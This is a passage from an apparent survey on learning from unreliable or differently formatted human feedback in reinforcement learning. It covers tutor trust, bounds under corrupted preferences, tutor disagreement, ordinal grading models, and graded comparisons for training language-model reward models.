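The trust formula gives high trust to false feedback when the learner can undo the resulting mistake. A perfect run of the bin task earns 94 points. If the tutor praises a misplaced object and the learner later removes it, the run can still earn 92. Once the learner has ended some run in the wrong state, which earns at most −10, the false praise gets a trust of at least 0.98. The mistake lowers the score by only two points here, but such errors would matter more in a task where small delays add up.

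*Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, by Scherf, Turan and Koert, adapts this check for tutors who recommend actions. The learner also measures how consistent the last ten recommendations in a state were and how uncertain the tutor seems, based on signs such as slow answers and facial movements. It uses the lowest of the three measures as its level of trust.

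In a simulated grid where the tutor gave bad advice in a single state, a learner that judged the advice by its results and consistency converged significantly faster than one whose trust didn't depend on the state, provided the bad advice kept changing. If the tutor always recommended the same wrong action, this advantage disappeared, and only using the tutor's signs of uncertainty restored it. The simulation made these signs wrong only 5% of the time, and the learner can't use them to detect a tutor who is confident and wrong. Scherf and colleagues also tried the method on robotic sorting tasks with 28 people.

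### Guarantees when some answers are corrupt

Some researchers drop all assumptions about where errors fall and limit only their number. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let an adversary reverse up to C answers over K episodes, with one comparison per episode. Their learner knows the transition probabilities and tries to do well in the worst fraction α of outcomes. Leaving out constants, logarithms and smaller terms, its total loss compared with the best policy is at most

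(d/κ) · √(K/α) + d·C / (κ·α),

where d is the number of features in the utility function and κ depends on the curve that links utilities to answers.

The first term bounds the loss from learning with honest but noisy answers. It grows with the square root of K, so its average per episode falls towards zero. The second term bounds the added loss from corruption. If the adversary reverses a fixed share of all answers, this term grows in proportion to K, and the bound no longer guarantees that the average loss approaches zero.

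The two terms are equal when C = √(αK). With 10,000 episodes and α = 0.1, C is about 32 answers, or 0.3%. The students who taught the backflip were wrong more than 100 times as often. But people's mistakes should usually do much less harm than the bound allows, because they partly cancel out, whereas an adversary can choose the most damaging answers to reverse.

### When tutors disagree

Tutors can also contradict each other without anyone being wrong. Suppose 60% of the people who judge a delivery robot want it to be fast, and 40% want it to be slow and careful. If a learner pools their answers, the frequencies are the same as those from a single judge who always prefers the faster robot but answers wrongly 40% of the time. A filter designed to catch mistakes will then treat the minority's answers as errors.

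Pooling also changes which option ranks first. If every pair of options is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks them by their share of wins, because each option's predicted number of wins must match its actual number. This is the Borda rule again, applied to a group of people.

Suppose the robot can take a fast route, a slow smooth route or a slow jerky one. The majority ranks them in that order, while the minority ranks the smooth route first, the jerky one second and the fast one last.

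| Route | Wins against fast | Wins against smooth | Wins against jerky | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Smooth | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Jerky | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted utility is highest for the smooth route, although 60% of people prefer the fast route to either alternative. The fast route would have ranked first if nobody had been shown the jerky one. So whoever selects the clips can change the ranking without noticing, even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

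*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) treats a tutor's group as hidden context, which affects the answers but which the learner doesn't observe. It proposes learning a distribution of utilities for each option, so that an option people disagree about looks different from one that everybody finds mediocre. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) instead clusters users by their yes-or-no judgements of single clips, and tests this with adapted versions of B-Pref's tutors.

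Signed precisions can make the problem of disagreement worse. If three doctors prefer a gentle treatment and a fourth consistently prefers a more aggressive one, the method of Hosseini and colleagues may give the fourth a negative precision and count that doctor's votes for the aggressive treatment as votes for the gentle one. Before using such a method, a designer needs some reason beyond the tutors' answers to believe that they share a goal.

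## Grades, ties and ratings compared with pairwise choices

When a tutor picks the better of two trajectories, the learner doesn't find out how much better it is, or whether either is any good. The tutor could convey more by calling the two equal, grading each one on a scale or ranking a longer list. A learner can turn grades into preferences but not the reverse. Wirth and colleagues add that it isn't clear whether people can supply the extra information reliably.

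### What grades settle

Suppose two tutors watch four clips of five steps each from the two-state example. Both value the middle reward at m = 0.9 and ignore discounting, so a steady step is worth 0.9, a risky step is worth 1, and a step in state 2 is worth 0. They grade each clip bad, fair or good, and both call anything below 3.5 bad. The lenient tutor calls a clip good if it is worth more than 4.25, while the strict tutor's cutoff is 4.75.

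| Clip | Utility | Lenient tutor | Strict tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five risky steps | 5 | good | good |
| Five steady steps | 4.5 | good | fair |
| Four risky steps, one in state 2 | 4 | fair | fair |
| Three risky steps, two in state 2 | 3 | bad | bad |

The four clips make six pairs, and each tutor's grades order five of them and leave one tied. The lenient tutor grades the second clip above the third, which shows that m is above 0.8 and the steady policy is better. The strict tutor gives those two clips the same grade, so the strict tutor's grades don't determine which policy the learner should choose. The two tutors would still agree about every pair if asked to compare the clips directly.

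Grades are efficient when there are many clips. A hundred clips make 4,950 pairs, and if a tutor divides the clips about evenly among three grades, a hundred grades order about two thirds of those pairs. Ranking all the clips by pairwise choices can take more than 500 questions. But if the tutor makes no mistakes, the learner will never discover the order within a grade, however often it asks for grades.

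Pairwise choices also leave out how good the tutor thinks each clip is in absolute terms. A tutor who ranks the four clips from best to worst might consider all of them excellent or all of them dangerous. White, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can't determine from such rankings alone how close its behavior is to what the tutor wants.

A shared grade also differs from a declared tie. If a tutor calls two clips equal, their utilities are probably close. But two clips with the same grade may have very different utilities, and two on either side of a grade threshold may have nearly equal ones. The lenient tutor gives the second clip the same grade as the first but a different grade from the third, although its utility differs from each of theirs by 0.5.

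### The ordered-threshold model

Statisticians have a standard model for grades, called the ordered or cumulative logit. It assumes that the tutor has a hidden utility for each clip and a set of thresholds that cut the utilities into grades. The probability that a clip with utility U gets grade k or lower is

P(grade ≤ k) = S( c · (tₖ − U) ),

where S is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model, c is the tutor's precision and tₖ is the threshold between grade k and the next one up. Subtracting the probability for grade k − 1 gives the chance of exactly grade k. With c = 4, the lenient tutor grades as follows:

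| Utility of clip | Bad | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 4.5 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The learner looks for the utilities and thresholds that make the recorded grades most likely. As with pairwise choices, the tutor's mistakes help. The first two clips usually both get "good", but the second gets "fair" about a quarter of the time, so over many similar clips the learner can detect a difference that an error-free tutor's grades would not show.

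Adding the same number to every utility and threshold leaves the probabilities unchanged, so grades show only how good a clip is relative to the tutor's own standards.

### Treating grades as evenly spaced numbers

A simpler method is to score the grades 0, 1 and 2 and look for step values that add up to those scores. The lenient tutor's scores for the four clips are 2, 2, 1 and 0. A learner can match them exactly by assigning 0.4 to each risky or steady step and −0.6 to each step in state 2. If we rescale these values so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1, m is 1.

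The strict tutor's scores are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The learner can match these exactly too, with 0.4 for a risky step, 0.2 for a steady one and −0.6 for a step in state 2. This gives m = 0.8, the one value at which the two policies are equally good. The true value is 0.9 for both tutors, but the fit is perfect, so it doesn't reveal the error. The strict tutor would have given the same grades for any m between 0.7 and 0.95. If the learner used only the order of the grades, it would conclude from the lenient tutor's grades that m is above 0.8, and from the strict tutor's only that m is between 0.6 and 1.

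White and colleagues avoid fixed spacing by setting the thresholds from the proportions of each grade. If the tutor called 30% of the clips bad, the lowest threshold goes where 30% of the fitted scores fall below it. Each clip's score R, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, then gives every grade a probability proportional to

exp( −k · (R − lower threshold) · (R − upper threshold) ),

where k measures the tutor's consistency. With only two grades, this simplifies to S(k·(R − t)) for the upper grade, which is the ordered-threshold model with a single threshold t.

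Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that this formula pulls all the clips in a grade towards the middle of its range, which erases real differences between them. This is true of the middle grades, but for the top and bottom grades the formula pushes scores outwards. The paper's method, R4, draws one clip from each grade, ranks the clips by their fitted utility and penalizes the squared difference between each clip's rank and its grade. Because there is one clip per grade, the correct ranks are the grades themselves, and the spacing between grades doesn't matter.

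To test this, they moved a share of simulated grades up or down by one step. On a double-pendulum balancing task, R4 with 80% of the grades disturbed did about as well as White and colleagues' method with 10%. A weakness of R4 is that when only one clip has a given grade, every draw includes that clip. Some participants in their study used a grade only once, so one careless grade could have a large effect.

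### Tutors with different or changing standards

Pooling grades from several tutors can rank a worse clip above a better one. Suppose the strict tutor sees only the five steady steps and calls them fair, while a very lenient tutor sees only the four risky steps with one in state 2 and calls them good. The risky clip then gets the higher grade, even though it is worse. Pairwise choices avoid this because the same person judges both clips together.

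The learner can fit separate thresholds for each tutor if the tutors have graded some of the same or similar clips. Different standards then even help, because the lenient and strict tutors each leave a different pair tied, and their grades together settle all six pairs. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) analyses this situation when users' thresholds are unknown. For n items, a number of ratings proportional to n·log n is enough to place items within a constant number of positions of their true rank. Getting closer takes far more ratings, because each additional user contributes less new information. The paper concludes that comparisons are much more efficient when the ranking has to be precise.

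Standards also change over time. A person who has watched a robot fall over fifty times may call its first wobbly step good, then call the same step bad a week later, so the early grade overrates the step. Kharyal and colleagues let people extend their scale by adding a grade below the lowest when they see a clip worse than any before. Their program also uses fine distinctions between poor clips early on and merges these grades once the robot improves.

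Rubrics, which define each grade in words, are another way to keep standards steady. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, gives a five-point example in which the top grade requires an answer to be correct, clear and notably helpful, and the bottom grade is for incorrect or unhelpful answers. Such definitions should bring tutors' thresholds closer together, but they also combine several qualities in one grade, so an answer that is correct but confusing doesn't fit any of the five definitions well.

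### Graded comparisons for language models

The book reports that developers usually collect something between a grade and a pairwise choice. People compare two answers on a scale such as "A much better, A better, tie, B better, B much better". Developers then often discard the strength of the preference. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta collected four levels of strength for Llama 3 but merged the top two in training and dropped the comparisons with the other two.

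Other developers keep the strength of each preference but choose numbers for it by hand. Some require a larger utility gap for "significantly better" than for "slightly better", and others count strong preferences two or three times. A third method replaces the labels with probabilities, such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these correspond to utility gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, so choosing the probabilities also sets the gaps.

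In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) learned these gaps from the data. They applied the ordered-threshold model to the difference between two answers' utilities and assumed that the thresholds are symmetric, so that "A slightly better" is as strong as "B slightly better". They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of seven-level human comparisons and tested the fitted utilities on two benchmarks, which gave 12 results for each method. Their method came first in seven, with an average score of 0.71, compared with 0.69, 0.69 and 0.67 for the three methods with hand-picked numbers.

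That is a modest gain, and one of the hand-picked methods beat theirs in the other five cases. (They also tried a version that penalizes utilities on the wrong side of any threshold, which generally did worse. Its formula as printed gives "slightly better" and "equal" the same loss, which could explain this if the program has the same mistake.)

The learned thresholds helped more with predicting how strong a preference was. On 448 held-out comparisons, the method predicted the exact level 30% of the time and came within one level 73% of the time. Fitting thresholds afterwards to the other methods' utilities gave at most 16% and 49%. Afsharrad and colleagues also report 55% and 85% on validation data, so accuracy seems to vary considerably between data sets.

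They also report that the method made 35% fewer errors than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit and that its errors were 87% smaller on average. The 87% figure is less meaningful because the method penalizes large thresholds. This keeps all the utilities small, so its errors would look smaller even if they were just as serious.

Their experiments with altered labels support the idea that thresholds can compensate for a change in rating standards. When they shifted every label by one level, the score on one benchmark stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. When they instead replaced labels at random, performance held up with 25% of the labels replaced and declined at higher percentages.

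A language model can also grade answers one at a time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives each answer a probability for every rating on a scale. To compare two answers, it calculates the chance that a rating drawn from one answer's distribution is higher than a rating drawn from the other's, much like ordinal Q-learning. The researchers also labelled some of the training data good, normal or bad, to tie the ratings to absolute quality. This raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by only 0.3 to 1 percentage points. But these benchmarks mostly test whether a model picks the better of two answers, so they can't show much benefit from knowing whether both are bad.

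### What a tie is worth

In the ordered-threshold model, a tie is the level between "slightly worse" and "slightly better". If d is the utility of A minus the utility of B, and the thresholds are −t and t, then

P(A wins) = S(d − t) and P(tie) = S(d + t) − S(d − t).

This is the same as Rao and Kupper's (1967) model of ties, with a different name for the threshold. Liu and colleagues reject that model because somebody has to tune the threshold and extending the model to five levels would add more thresholds. The method of Afsharrad and colleagues is such an extension, but it learns its thresholds from the data, so this objection mostly no longer applies.

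Liu and colleagues give "better" a value of 1, a tie 0.5 and "worse" 0 in their loss function, with values in between for finer levels. This works if the average label equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer, whatever scale people use. They suggest making this explicit in the instructions, for example by defining "slightly better" as an answer that 75% of people would prefer.

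People are unlikely to meet this condition exactly. If they follow the ordered-threshold model with t = 1, a true gap of 0.5 appears as 0.40 and a gap of 4 as 3.58. This distorts the spacing of the utilities, but much less than random slips do.

To compare scales, Liu and colleagues trained two small language models on the same pairs with labels of different precision. The table shows how often the trained models picked the better answer on a separate benchmark, averaged over five runs:

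| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding the tie. On held-out pairs from the training data, the differences were under one percentage point.

However, a large reward model supplied all the labels. If it gave an answer an 80% chance of being better, the two-level label was wrong a fifth of the time, while the five-level scale had a label for exactly 80%. The experiment therefore shows that removing random noise from labels helps, but not that people can judge probabilities this finely, which Wirth and colleagues doubted.

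A second experiment kept the number of labels at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. When 25%, 50% or 75% of the labels were ties, accuracy on the separate benchmark stayed within two points of the result with no ties. So a data set with many ties can be nearly as useful as one with none, and developers who discard ties lose usable information. When all the labels were ties, accuracy fell below 50%, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same utility.

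### Ratings and comparisons in experiments with people

The study by White and colleagues suggests that people find absolute scores easier to give than comparisons. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) notes that researchers often ask for comparisons because they assume the opposite. White and colleagues had 20 people each teach one of three simulated robots, spending 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between two clips. The participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 choices, and described the choices as more demanding and discouraging. However, they were evenly divided on which format they preferred.

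A choice took 6.9 seconds and a rating 4.3, but each choice involved two clips, so choosing was faster per clip, at about 3.4 seconds. With only two grades, a rating carries at most one bit of information, the same as a choice, so the main advantage of ratings here was that people gave more of them.

The robots learned about as well from ratings as from choices on one task, and better from ratings on another. The third task was a backflip. The researchers judged it from videos and thought the best result came from ratings. The groups had only six or seven people each, and one person's ratings on the first task produced a very poor policy. White and colleagues also show results for the three best participants per task, where the advantage of ratings is clearer, but this is weak evidence because they selected those participants by their results.

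The participants might have done better with more grades. When one of the researchers taught a simulated cheetah with two to eight grades, three to seven worked better than two or eight, but this test involved only one expert and three runs per setting. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight people chose their own scales, used between 4 and 12 grades, and often gave different grades to clips with similar true rewards. When each person gave 100 grades, R4 averaged 1,410 points on a hopping robot, compared with 724 for the method of White and colleagues.

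The participants rated the workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they gave feedback only as ratings, so the study doesn't show whether comparisons would have been harder. Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with three preference-based methods in simulation. R4 reached significantly higher final scores than every other method on four of six tasks. Each method could ask the same number of questions, although a comparison requires watching two clips. However, the simulated tutor graded clips exactly by their true reward, which gave R4 more information per answer than a person could reliably provide.

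The tasks differ, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the finding that comparisons are more efficient. A robot that keeps falling over needs to learn which behaviour is acceptable at all, and a few coarse grades show this quickly. Choosing the best of several good policies depends on small differences that coarse grades don't capture.

### Ranked lists

A tutor who ranks four clips gives an order for all six pairs. The Bradley–Terry model extends to such rankings if we assume that the tutor picks the best clip, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking clip i is exp(c·Uᵢ) divided by the sum of the same expression over the remaining clips. A tutor with c = 4 would rank the four clips in the example correctly about 75% of the time. A tutor who misreads the best clip and puts it last gets three of the six pairs wrong, so the pairs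 aren't separate pieces of evidence.

*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared six interfaces on text summaries and image colours. People took significantly longer per round with lists than with pairs, but about the same time or less per item.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested whether groups also produce better policies. Ten experts taught simulated robots for 21 minutes with pairs and 21 minutes with an interface for comparing groups of clips. The group interface produced the better policy in seven of the ten sessions, with an average reward of 1,043 compared with 648 for pairs. The evidence is weak, because if the two were equally good, one or the other would still win at least seven sessions in about a third of such studies. The group interface also suggested which clips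 to compare, and participants were told to follow these suggestions two thirds of the time, so some of the gain may come from better choices of clips rather than from comparing them in groups.

### Combining formats

If grades are good for coarse distinctions and comparisons for fine ones, a learner could use both. White and colleagues propose starting with ratings and switching to comparisons later. Kupcsik and colleagues (2015) had already built a learner that accepts both preferences and numeric scores. According to Wirth and colleagues, it performed better with a mixture of the two, but more experiments with people are needed to show how best to combine them.

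*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with pairwise choices to find the best few items using a small number of judgements. Ratings can be cheaper, but they don't separate close candidates, so the method must determine when a comparison is worth the extra cost.
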